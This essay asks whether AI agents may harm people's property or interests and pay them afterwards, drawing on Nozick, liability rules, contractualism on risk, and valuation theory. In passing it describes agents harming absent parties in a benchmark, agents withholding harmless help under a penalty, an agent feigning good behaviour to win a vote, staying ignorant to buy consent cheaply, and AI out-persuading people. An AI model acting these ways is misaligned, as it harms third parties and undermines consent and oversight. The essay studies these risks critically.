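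Sobel questions whether such fear is rational in someone who is certain to judge the whole episode, payment included, no worse than if it had never happened. Nozick expected people to be afraid anyway. The objection is stronger if people aren't certain that the payment will be enough. Suppose an agent is allowed to enter studios at night and pay for whatever it disturbs. In a town with 100 studios, it enters two a month and pays both owners in full. If the other 98 owners each spend 50 dollars a month on better locks, together they lose 4,900 dollars a month, and no single entry is clearly responsible. Each entry can pass a no-worse-off test that covers only the studio entered, even though permission to enter leaves most owners worse off.

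This is a good argument for requiring consent before an agent injures someone, enters their home or deletes their files. It is weak for trivial crossings, since few people will take precautions because an agent might briefly block their parking space. A consent rule also doesn't remove all the fear, because people may still doubt that agents will follow it.

Nozick's deepest objection is that a system of paid crossings "embodies the use of persons as means". Sobel's description of cross and compensate suggests an answer. The rule forbids crossing one person's boundary without payment, even to save several others from the same treatment. Anyone whose boundary is crossed must therefore be left no worse off by her own standards, so she is not sacrificed for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that compensation may make up for lost welfare but not for the wrong of using someone.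 In a later chapter, Nozick describes a property right in something as the right to decide what happens to it, and paying the owner afterwards doesn't let her make that decision.

Suppose the agent opens Mira's studio at night so that the firm's owner can play her piano for an hour. It leaves the piano in perfect condition with 200 dollars on the lid, and she would have rented it out for 150. She may still mind that she wasn't asked. A defender of cross and compensate can say that this is part of her loss, so the payment must cover it. The payment would then be small for some people and very large for others. For someone who would accept no sum, cross and compensate becomes a requirement of consent. But the agent has to know what sum, if any, Mira would accept before it opens the door, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

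The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if rights protect only a person's welfare, they don't protect her from interference that improves it. For example, an agent might reorganize Mira's recordings against her wishes because she will work faster afterwards. Sobel responds that only her own assessment counts. This prevents the agent from relying on its opinion of what is good for her, but not from predicting her assessment and acting on the prediction. The no-worse-off criterion measures outcomes, and Mira may be 50 dollars ahead. But a designer who also wants people to decide what happens to their own things has a reason to require consent, no matter how much valuation improves.

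Some of Nozick's critics think payment and consent serve entirely different purposes. Warren quotes the libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett, who distinguished a purchase price, which makes an exchange permissible, from compensation, which is an attempt to restore what someone took. Warren also points out that Nozick seems committed to saying that an adequate offer of compensation prevents a violation even if the person clearheadedly refuses it. An agent that worked this way would report that it had compensated Mira even if she returned the 200 dollars.

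### Whether Nozick can limit the principle

Sobel's larger criticism is that Nozick uses cross and compensate for pollution but resists it elsewhere without a good reason. He argues that Nozick's view would be more coherent if Nozick either accepted the principle without restriction or rejected it. The principle already forbids any crossing that would require an impossible payment, so such cases don't show that it needs a limit.

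The best reply, I think, is one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account makes available.

When an agent can feasibly negotiate in advance, it should not cross a person's boundary without consent, because negotiation is the best way to find out what compensation it owes. When it can't, a liability rule may be the only option. This gives Nozick a reason to treat pollution, which affects huge numbers of people, differently from drilling beside one studio. But the difficulty of negotiating doesn't answer the objection about using people as means, which applies however many people are affected.

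Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, criticizes a narrower use of compensation. Nozick argued that a protective agency may stop outsiders from using risky methods to enforce their rights against its clients, if it compensates those it puts at a disadvantage. Varden argues that the compensation either adds nothing to his account or conflicts with his commitment to voluntary agreement. A similar dilemma can apply to an agent. If it was entitled to drill, it owes Mira nothing, and if it wasn't, paying her can't entitle it to.

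Nozick thought this kind of dilemma "too short", because someone's right to act may be conditional on his paying compensation. That is coherent, and liability rules work this way. But it doesn't explain why the condition should be payment when the agent could have asked for agreement.

### The case for liability rules, and where it fails

Calabresi and Melamed answer that asking can be more trouble than it is worth, or fail altogether. Owners may hold out for a larger share, and nobody can negotiate with every possible victim of an accident. Even two people who can easily talk may miss a good bargain. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* explains that each side often knows only its own valuation, and argues that some elaborate liability rules might then produce more efficient transfers than consensual trade. If the firm would gain only 1,000 dollars from Tuesday and Mira would accept 900, both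 could profit from a deal at 950. But if she guesses that the firm has more to gain and insists on 1,200, the firm will refuse.

In a 1996 article, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that where bargaining is impossible, a liability rule can do better than a property rule even if courts can't measure each victim's loss. The court needs only a good estimate of the average loss to set damages. The injurer, who knows its own gain, then goes ahead only if that gain exceeds the damages.

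Suppose three firms would gain $600, $1,000 and $1,400 from jobs that each harm one person. Each victim is equally likely to lose $400 or $2,000, whatever the firm gains, so the average loss is $1,200. The court can't tell which victims would lose more.

| Rule | Jobs that go ahead | Expected gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may harm without paying | All three | −600 |
| Firms may not harm | None | 0 |
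| Firms pay 1,200 for each harm | The job worth 1,400 | +200 |
| Firms pay 500 for each harm | All three | −600 |

Charging the true average stops the two jobs that cost more than they bring in and permits the one that doesn't. If the court underestimates the loss at 500 dollars, every firm goes ahead, and the total is as bad as if firms paid nothing. Victims also end up 700 dollars short on average. A ban would have been better for the victims and for the total.

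Valuers can reasonably misjudge what something is worth to its owner. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney says his land is worth 12,000 dollars to him, while neighbours have sold identical plots for 10,000. He may be lying to get more, or he may be attached to the place. Because officials can't easily tell, they pay what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be too little or too much. This practice will tend to undercompensate sentimental owners, and an agent's operator who supplies the evidence has an incentive to present the owner as a liar.

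Paying everyone the average loss doesn't satisfy a no-worse-off criterion, even if the average is accurate. If the firm pays $1,200 to someone who lost $2,000, that person is $800 worse off, and overpaying someone else who lost $400 doesn't reduce that shortfall. An agent that relies on an average should therefore report that it expects some people to be worse off.

Compensation based on the average value can also go wrong if the agent chooses what to take. Suppose it may take old guitars for 1,200 dollars each. Half the owners value theirs at 400 dollars and half at 2,000, and each guitar is worth three quarters as much to the firm, so 300 or 1,500. The agent takes only the guitars worth 1,500 to the firm. Each of their owners loses 800 dollars, and each transfer destroys 500 dollars of value, even though the court estimated the average correctly. Kaplow and Shavell themselves generally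 favoured property rules for the taking of possessions.

A low official price also discourages an agent from seeking consent when it could get it. If a valuer would price Mira's Tuesday at 500 dollars and she would ask for at least 900, an agent free to choose between valuation and consent will never ask her. A price of 2,500 dollars would give it a reason to ask, but would also block some worthwhile jobs when nobody can reach her. The designer can avoid relying on the price alone by allowing credit under a valuation only when the agent could not feasibly have obtained consent, and by having someone other than the agent decide whether it could have.

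## When prior agreement is unavailable or unreliable

The drilling firm's agent could ask Mira for her consent because she was one person with a known address and a fairly predictable loss. Other acts affect a thousand people at once, affect people nobody can identify, or carry only a small chance of hurting anyone. Requiring everyone's agreement in these cases would rule out many acts that nearly everyone wants.

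### One refusal among a thousand

Suppose the firm's next job requires shutting off the water to 1,000 households for a day. The firm gains 100,000 dollars and each household loses 20 dollars, so the job creates a surplus of 80,000 dollars. If each household is 99.9 percent likely to accept a fair offer, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If each is 99 percent likely to accept, the chance that all of them accept is about 1 in 23,000.

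Some refusals will be strategic. The agent offers each household 60 dollars, which covers its loss of 20 and passes on half of the surplus, and 999 accept. Dev, the last to reply, asks for 30,000. He may well get it, because the firm would still be 10,060 dollars ahead after paying him. Neighbours who expect this will all want to reply last.

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an alternative to strict consent. In its example, one person could gain $100,000 by imposing a $20,000 loss on another. In return for agreeing, the other person might reasonably ask for $60,000, which covers the loss and half of the remaining $80,000. The post favors negotiating beforehand. Where that is impractical, it would allow people to impose some reversible losses on others, provided they actually reverse the losses and share the surplus fairly. It counts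 a car destroyed by a falling rocket as a reversible loss because money can replace the car, but not the destruction of an irreplaceable work of art.

The post also says that negotiation fails with holdouts, who insist on an unfairly large share, but that one can still treat them fairly. On this view, the firm may turn off Dev's water and pay him the same 60 dollars as everyone else. He ends up 40 dollars ahead, so the proposal also answers Nozick's complaint that the person who crosses a boundary keeps all the gains.

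But the agent can't tell from Dev's demand whether he is bluffing. If he depends on a home dialysis machine, which needs a steady supply of water, 30,000 dollars may not make up for a day without it. Strict consent protects him even if he keeps his illness private, while the LessWrong proposal protects him only if someone finds out that his loss is neither small nor reversible. Before anyone overrides a holdout, a person independent of the agent should find out why he refuses. The agent should also look for an option that doesn't need his agreement. If a temporary pipe to Dev's flat costs 500 dollars, for example, the agent can keep his water running and no longer needs to buy his consent.

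A comment beneath the post describes a way to discourage excessive demands without overriding anyone, and attributes it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who receives an unfair demand accepts it only some of the time, just rarely enough that the other side would have expected more from asking for a fair share. For Dev, let r be his loss, f the fair payment and D his demand. The agent accepts with a probability q such that

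$$q < \frac{f-r}{D-r}$$

If Dev asks for 100 dollars, he would gain 80 after his loss, compared with 40 from the fair offer. The agent therefore accepts slightly less than half the time, so that he expects to gain less than 40. This rule works well between two people. But on a street of 1,000 households, one rejected demand can stop the whole job. If ten households each ask for 100 dollars, the chance that the agent accepts all ten is below 1 in 1,000. When losses are small, reversible and spread over many people, it seems better to let an independent valuer set the payment once negotiation has failed. The agent should then report that it paid Dev without his consent.

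A designer can also reduce the number of potential holdouts by limiting which losses entitle someone to object. The post points out that Bob doesn't owe Alice damages just because she dislikes his haircut. One of its readers adds the example of a business that loses customers to a competitor who serves them better. A no-worse-off criterion that counted every loss would let that business veto its competitor's improvements.

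### People the agent cannot ask

The agent could at least put its offer to Dev, but it can't do that with next year's tenants, or with colleagues in another department who rely on a shared file without anyone knowing.

Choudhury and colleagues measured how often AI agents harm such people, and whether a penalty for side effects helps. Their benchmark, FavorBench, places two agents in a small software project with five services. Two services belong to the agents, and three belong to absent teams that never act or join the conversation. One agent can't finish its task without a change to a file that the other agent owns. The agents are supposed to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable, so the owner may make the change as a favour. In a "trap" task, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a more careful change would help the requester just as much. For example,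 the obvious change might raise a size limit for every service, while the careful one would create a separate limit for the requester. The agents' own tests don't reveal the damage. The researchers count a favour as harmful if an absent team's hidden tests fail and then pass again once the change is undone.

The penalty experiment used one model, GPT-6-Luna, for both agents, in 20 runs of 10 trap tasks. With the penalty, the share of favours that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. Owners also did favours in fewer tasks, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, and the requesters' success rate dropped by the same seven points. Harmful favours fell from about 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from about 87 to 107, so most of the change came from agents helping more carefully, though some withheld harmless help. In one task, an owner safely extended how long a service kept its logs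 when there was no penalty, but under the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the file unchanged.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about the harm. In a separate condition without the penalty, the researchers told agents which edits had caused failures. The harmful share fell further, to 20.7 percent, and favours rose to 87 percent of tasks. Both methods depended on tests that someone had already written for the absent teams. Most absent people have no such tests, and even with them at least a fifth of favours still did damage.

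It worked better to add a reviewer, which the researchers scripted to approve only changes that harmed no absent team. When the reviewer was always available, the unreviewed favours stopped and requesters succeeded in 93 percent of tasks instead of 54. Unlike the scripted reviewer, a human representative wouldn't know every harm in advance, but could still refuse a change or suggest a safer method. That seems the best available protection for people who can't speak for themselves. But the representative's approval isn't the same as those people's consent, so an agent may count compensation to them only if it is based on a neutral valuation of their loss.

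### Accepting a risk and suffering the harm

Suppose drilling has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down Mira's ceiling. She might accept 50 dollars to run that risk, even though she would refuse any offer from the firm for a certain collapse. If she knows the odds and agrees, her consent is good evidence that the 50 dollars covers the risk. But if the ceiling falls, she is far worse off than before. Whether the agent kept its rule then depends on whether the criterion compares her prospects or her actual outcome.

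Philosophers dispute a similar question within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. They disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody yet knows whom a harm will strike. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops the ex ante version, which measures each person's complaint before the outcome and discounts it by the probability of harm. The ex post version gives a foreseeable victim's complaint its full weight, even if nobody can name the victim in advance.

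In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's main example and then criticizes his view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die with the second and death is a much greater burden than a paralysed leg. Frick favours the second. Suppose full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8. Then the first vaccine gives a child called Ann 8, and the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. The doctors could tell even a bereaved family that the choice was in their child's best interest at the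 time.

This is a strong argument for letting people accept small risks, and there is also a practical one. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that truly do not allow harms to be added up across people "would rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Similarly, an agent that needed consent for every risk could hardly send out a delivery van.

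Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You have to choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing whoever is inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will crack and leave each occupant slightly disfigured, at a wellbeing of 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected wellbeing of 250/26, or 9.62, while shooting at the others gives 247.5/26, or 9.52. On Frick's view, you should now let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box, although only your information has changed. Rüger thinks this amounts to sacrificing one life to spare many people a minor harm, which contractualism was supposed to rule out.

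The objection is especially serious for AI agents, because they may be able to control what they know. Suppose the firm's files show that Mira's ceiling is the only weak one on the street. If the agent leaves the files unopened, it can tell all 100 owners that each faces a 1 in 100 chance of a collapse, and buy their consent cheaply. A designer can prevent this by requiring the agent to calculate the odds from everything it could have learned at reasonable cost. Frick's view is compatible with this requirement. Rüger reports that Frick would allow doctors to use a vaccine without finding out which children it will fail if the test is very expensive, on the grounds that there are justifiable limits on what they must spend.

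The two versions also have different implications for compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten injuries are foreseeable. Endörfer objects that the ex ante view supports only compensation discounted by the unlikelihood of harm, and calls this callous. Suppose a million dollars would make up for a lost arm. Paying everyone under the flight paths one dollar would cost ten million dollars, the same as paying ten victims a million each, but it would leave Jeb 999,999 dollars short.

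Some ex ante contractualists would leave him with more than a dollar. Endörfer quotes Rahul Kumar, who thinks a principle permitting air travel should require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. Endörfer doubts that the ex ante view can explain why the claim should cover the full injury. He thinks the ex post view can explain this, and that it would prohibit fewer useful activities than its critics fear.

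For people who never agreed to a risk, an agent should therefore compare actual outcomes and treat Jeb's dollar as one dollar towards his loss. Mira's case is different because she accepted the odds. If she also agreed to bear the loss, the agent can report that she consented to the risk, but not that she ended up no worse off. It could offer her 50 dollars for the risk and full payment for the ceiling if it falls. The operator should also add up risks across all its agents. If 100,000 copies each take one action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, about ten people will be seriously injured, even though each copy can truthfully call its own action safe.

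### Emergencies and imagined agreement

A pipe bursts in Mira's studio while she is unreachable on a flight. The agent can stop the water by cutting a 200-dollar lock, which would prevent 20,000 dollars in damage. She hasn't consented, but she would almost certainly agree if the agent could ask her. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent.

The case for acting is strong because the act serves Mira herself and waiting would cost her far more. She is 19,800 dollars better off than she would have been without the agent. But an exception for emergencies should apply only if the harm will arrive before she can answer, and only to the least intrusive act that will work. If she has already said that nobody may enter, the agent should respect that, and once she lands, she should decide what happens next. If the firm's drilling burst the pipe, the agent can't claim credit for the rescue, because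 her position must be compared with what it was before the drilling. The broken lock is then part of what the firm owes her.

Hypothetical consent is much weaker evidence when someone else gets the benefit. The LessWrong post asks what it would take for a person to agree, but that question has too many answers. In its example, the person would accept any price from $20,000 to $100,000, so an agent could pay the lowest and truthfully say the person would have agreed. The post avoids this by requiring a fair split, but a commenter objects that there is no "standardized consensus notion of fairness". Another complains that the post leaves out power, because it picks situations in which fairness is enforceable. An agent that has already acted may also hold most of the evidence about what its victim would have said.

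Hypothetical consent can justify a rescue, but it can't replace actual agreement. Outside emergencies, a claim that Mira "would have agreed" to 900 dollars is an estimate of her loss, and the agent should submit it to the same independent valuation as any other estimate.

### Approval by vote

Communities often settle matters by vote when they can't get everyone to agree. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a vote to decide whether an AI agent may run and how much computing it may use. Verified people pay into one of two pools, one for authorizing the agent and one for halting it, in a currency kept separate from the agent's computing budget. If the contributions to a pool are c₁, c₂ and so on, its score is

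$$S = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

Suppose five supporters give 4 units each. The square root of 4 is 2, so their score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. A single objector who gives 36 units gets a score of 6² = 36. The supporters gave only 20 units in total, but their score is higher because it depends on the number of contributors as well as the size of their contributions. The agent therefore still runs, provided that the supporters' score reaches a quorum and exceeds the objectors' by a set margin, and that an outside check has found the agent safe. The margin can be larger for starting an agent than for letting it continue.

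Such a vote would solve the problem of holdouts. If Dev's 999 neighbours each give one unit to authorize the water shutoff, their score is 999², or 998,001. Dev would have to contribute almost a million units to stop it. But the vote prevents holdouts by taking away his veto, so it can't count as his consent. It also doesn't establish how much he stands to lose. If the shutoff goes ahead, the mechanism spends his contribution on running and overseeing the agent he opposed.

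If investigators confirm that the agent did harm, the model compensates harmed objectors from a deposit that the agent's deployer forfeits. Only people who contributed to the halting side qualify, so a harmed neighbour who never heard about the vote gets nothing, and neither does a supporter who turns out to be harmed. The payments add up to the deposit, whether or not it covers the losses. Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to mostly reversible effects on a definable community, and they present a formal model but no experiment.

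A vote is a reasonable way to decide whether a useful job should go ahead despite a few refusals. It doesn't entitle the agent to report that Dev agreed, and the agent still needs a neutral valuation before it can credit a payment to him. The case is closer to consent if he joined a housing cooperative whose rules let members vote to shut off the water for up to three days a year, because he then accepted the risk of being outvoted, within limits he could assess. That acceptance wouldn't cover a vote to demolish his flat.

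Chandra and colleagues also don't solve the problem that a capable agent could persuade the people whose votes decide whether it runs, or feign good behaviour for them. Votes on a bridge or a park don't raise this problem.

### When the agent does the asking

An agent that asks Mira for permission could manipulate her in the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

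| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours beforehand and could win cash bonuses. The AI did especially well with people who initially opposed the proposal. Of these, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

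None of this measures whether people will consent to being harmed. Mira may guard her studio more carefully than her opinion of a policy, although the donations show that AI can also persuade people to give money. If an agent's arguments lower her asking price from 900 dollars to 600, her signature no longer shows that 600 covers her loss. She may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning that the drill is quieter than she thought, or because she heard twenty true facts in favour of agreeing and none against.

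Banning agents from building psychological profiles wouldn't solve this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results from earlier research on personalization. One large set of experiments found that personalization had only a small effect, and that how much factual information the AI's replies contained mattered more. That makes consent harder to protect, because valid consent requires the agent to give Mira facts. Someone with no stake in her answer should choose which facts she gets, and should include those that count against the deal.

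Limiting how much the agent writes would help, but not enough. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took roughly 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It was still about as persuasive as a champion debater with hours of preparation, and few people would want to face that much persuasive skill when deciding whether to let a firm drill next to their studio.

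A safer procedure would keep the agent out of the conversation. An independent service could send Mira a short notice in fixed wording that states the act, the likely harms and their odds, the payment offered, and that refusing will stop the drilling. She could answer the next day, after asking anyone she likes for advice. The service could also compare the payments people accept with independent estimates of their losses, and investigate any operator whose agents keep getting consent for unusually low payments. Nobody appears to have tested whether these measures protect people from a persuasive agent.

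The agent also shouldn't be allowed to keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. If Mira has a 95 percent chance of refusing each request, independent of her earlier answers, there is about a 79 percent chance that she will agree at least once in 30 requests. Her first refusal should therefore stand unless the offer or the facts change materially, and the independent service should decide whether they have.

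## Valuing the loss from the victim's position before the harm

When an agent can't reach the person it will harm, or nobody can trust the answer it got from her, it can use a neutral estimate of her loss and count a payment only up to that amount. If the estimate is 10,000 dollars and the operator pays 7,000, the agent must report that she is 3,000 short. If the operator pays 12,000, she keeps the extra 2,000, but the agent can't count it towards what it owes anyone else.

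The independent valuer has to estimate what compensation the victim would have asked for while she could still refuse. The valuer also has to decide what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### The payment that restores a person's earlier welfare

Economists put a price on a loss in two ways. Willingness to accept, or WTA, is another name for a person's reservation price. Willingness to pay, or WTP, is the most she would give up to avoid the loss. Let U be her utility, a number that is higher the better off she is by her own standards, and let w be her wealth before the harm. Her WTA is then the A, and her WTP the P, that solve

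$$U(w + A,\ \text{harmed}) = U(w,\ \text{unharmed}), \qquad U(w - P,\ \text{unharmed}) = U(w,\ \text{harmed})$$

The first equation applies the no-worse-off criterion to the harm and the payment together, so A is the payment that leaves the victim as well off as she would have been without the harm. In the second, she pays P to avoid the harm and ends up as badly off as if she had suffered it. P, her willingness to pay (WTP), is normally smaller than A, so an agent that paid its victims their WTP would normally leave them worse off.

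The first equation may have no solution. DeMartino explains in *Harming Irreparably* that economists rule this out by assuming that preferences are continuous and that goods can substitute for one another, so some finite sum always makes up for a finite loss. That seems reasonable for a few months of bad sleep but much less so for the death of a child.

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse, and its night deliveries will keep a neighbour called Farid awake for three months. Let his utility be the natural logarithm of his savings, minus 0.223 if he loses sleep. The logarithm makes each extra dollar matter less the more he has, and 0.223 is the logarithm of 1.25, which keeps the figures round.

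| | With savings of 40,000 | With savings of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility he loses with his sleep | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Least he would accept (WTA) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Most he would pay (WTP) | 8,000 | 1,600 |

Farid starts with 40,000 dollars. Before the deliveries begin, one of the agent's lorries demolishes his uninsured workshop, and he spends 32,000 dollars rebuilding it. The noise from the deliveries will disturb his sleep just as much as it would have before, but he would now accept 2,000 dollars in compensation instead of 10,000.

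A careless valuer might repay the 32,000 and add 2,000 for the sleep, which would leave Farid with 42,000 dollars. He needs 50,000 to be as well off as he was at the start, because it takes that much for the extra savings to make up for the lost sleep. The operator therefore owes him 42,000 in compensation, 8,000 more than the careless valuer would award. The valuer has to use Farid's wealth from before the first harm to value every later harm. Otherwise, the agent can reduce the compensation owed for each harm by doing another one first.

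This doesn't help a neighbour who never had more than 8,000 dollars. Her own WTA really is 2,000, so an agent that wants to compensate neighbours as cheaply as possible will send its lorries past her house. She ends up no worse off by her own standards, which satisfies the criterion, but many people will still find this unfair. *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (Avraham 2006) describes the ideal of horizontal equity, under which the law treats like injuries alike. A designer could adopt it by setting a minimum payment for each common kind of injury and paying the victim's own WTA where that is higher.

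Another objection is that people wouldn't choose to insure themselves against such losses. Avraham reports that scholars disagree about this, and some oppose damages for pain and suffering altogether. Their argument applies well to Farid. A dollar is worth the same to him whether he is tired or rested, so he has no reason to pay premiums while he sleeps well to have more money when he doesn't. But he would still want 10,000 dollars to give up his sleep. A court can use the amount of insurance he would buy to decide how to spread losses that will happen anyway, whereas a no-worse-off criterion concerns what the agent must pay for causing a loss.

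### Asking for a price or for a sum to make the victim whole

The wording of a valuation question can change the answer a great deal. McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer's *Framing the Jury* (1995) tested this on mock jurors who set damages for pain and suffering. Some took a "selling price" perspective and gave the sum they would need to be paid to undergo the injury. Others took a "making whole" perspective and gave the sum that would restore someone after it had happened. For the same injuries, awards from the selling-price perspective were about twice as high, according to Avraham.

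Avraham reports that American courts don't let a plaintiff's lawyer ask jurors what the victim would have demanded beforehand to accept the injury, or what they themselves would want for going through it. Jurors instead hear that their only measure is their "collective enlightened conscience". An operator that trained a valuation model on past court awards would therefore be using answers to the making-whole question, and the experiment suggests that these may be about half of what the victims would have asked for.

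The higher price named before the harm isn't always the better estimate of lost welfare. Someone who imagines losing a leg may think only of the loss and overlook how well people adapt, so her price may overstate the welfare she would lose. After five years without the leg she would know more about it, but she wouldn't have chosen to find out. If the agent had asked first, it would have had to pay the price she named, even if she was mistaken, and it shouldn't pay less because it didn't ask. A valuer can reduce the mistake by estimating what price she would have named if she had known how people with the same injury fare.

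The starting point also affects how experienced judges value harm. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, gave 199 judges a case about a man left permanently blind because a nurse brought infected equipment into an eye operation. In one version, he could see before the operation, which was meant to protect his sight. In the other, he had been blind for four years, and the operation would have restored his sight completely. The median award for his lost enjoyment of life was 2.5 million dollars when he lost his sight and 1.5 million when he failed to regain it.

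Some of that difference may be justified, since a man who has been blind for four years has had time to adapt. Rachlinski and Wistrich tried to remove this reason by describing the same later life in both versions. I worry more about how much the judges disagreed. In each version, the middle half of the awards ranged from $1 million to $5 million, so the choice of judge could matter more than the choice of starting point. An agent that needs only one valuation of a serious injury may get full credit for a payment that most other valuers would consider too small.

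### Why the gap between accepting and paying is disputed

The same gap appears with far less valuable things. In an experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, students would pay a median of $2.87 for a university coffee mug, but students who had been given one wanted $7.12 to part with it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt reviewed 76 studies and found a ratio of a little over three. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tunçel and Hammitt used a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme ratios. In both reviews, the gap was smaller for ordinary goods than for things people rarely trade, such as clean air.

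Wealth can't explain much of this gap. It made Farid's WTA only a quarter higher than his WTP, even for a loss worth a fifth of his savings. For a mug, the effect of wealth should be negligible. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that ordinary theory allows a large gap for things with few substitutes, but a mug has many substitutes.

Many psychologists and economists think that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Klass and Zeiler (2013), in *Against Endowment Theory*, dispute the related claim, popular with legal scholars since the early 1990s, that merely owning a thing makes people value it more. One reason for doubt is a 2005 experiment by Zeiler and Charles Plott. They gave participants practice, kept their answers anonymous and made sure they understood that naming their true price was in their interest. Under these conditions, the gap between what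 people would pay for a mug and what they would accept to sell one disappeared.

If Farid would really suffer more from losing his sleep than he would enjoy gaining it, the payment has to cover that suffering, but it need not cover any amount he adds to his price because he thinks he is opening a negotiation. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the wrong substitute in both cases, since it measures what he would pay for something he already has. The valuer should keep willingness to accept (WTA) as the target and look for better evidence of it, such as what people like Farid have accepted for similar noise when they were free to refuse. Hotel bills are weaker evidence because they show the cost of sleeping somewhere else, which may not be a good replacement for sleeping at home.

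### Comparing with what would have happened

Up to this point, "unharmed" has meant Farid's life without the deliveries. In many cases it is less obvious what the agent's act should be compared with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action, which might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard medical practice. For a finite number of possible outcomes, their measure of harm is

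$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\cdot \max\big\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\big\}$$

Here a is the agent's action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action is ā, and y\* is an outcome it could have led to. The valuer works out how likely each y\* was, given what did happen, and how much better off the person would have been with it. Outcomes that would have left her worse off count as zero.

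The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so the survival rate is the same, but half of the people it kills would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. The second also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, which is why the averages match. An agent that compared only averages would rate the two treatments equally and overlook the harm caused by the second.

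The valuer should also work out the harm as if nobody had paid, convert it into money using the victim's WTA, and only then consider the payment. Otherwise, a payment to the victim included in y raises U(a, x, y) and may reduce the measured harm to zero, which brings back the loophole.

The formula also gives a strange result when something else was about to cause the same damage. Say the agent's lorry crushes Farid's van, worth 15,000 dollars, and a second company's lorry would have crushed it a minute later. Without the agent, Farid would have had his van for only one more minute, so the measured harm is almost nothing. The second company owes nothing either, because its lorry never touched the van. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. It is much worse for software, because an operator could send a second agent a minute behind the first and claim that neither made any difference.

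Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by measuring harm along particular causal paths. The valuer assumes that the second lorry behaves as it actually did. Since that lorry didn't crush the van, the valuer compares the actual outcome with one in which the van survives, and the agent is responsible for the full 15,000.

But holding other causes fixed would be wrong if the agent had broken Farid's window to stop a fire that was about to destroy his house. The comparison would then have to include the fire, because stopping it was the agent's purpose. Both cases can have the same causal structure, in which a smaller harm prevents a larger one. Richens and his colleagues conclude that the valuer must say which kind of harm is in question.

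In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern seek a single definition of harm. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing the person could normally expect. Roughly, an act harms the person if it actually causes an outcome below that level and a different act would have led to a better outcome in the relevant causal comparison. Their test for causation can hold other events fixed, so it can count the first lorry as the cause of the damage even though a second was on its way. On this definition, the agent harmed Farid if his default is to have a working van.

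Richens and his colleagues object that a fixed default utility can overlook real losses. Someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize harms her, even if she is still far richer than most people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern can reply that the default depends on the situation, and that hers now includes the prize. This seems right, but then someone has to choose the default utility for each case, just as someone had to choose the default action, and either choice can make a large loss count as a small one.

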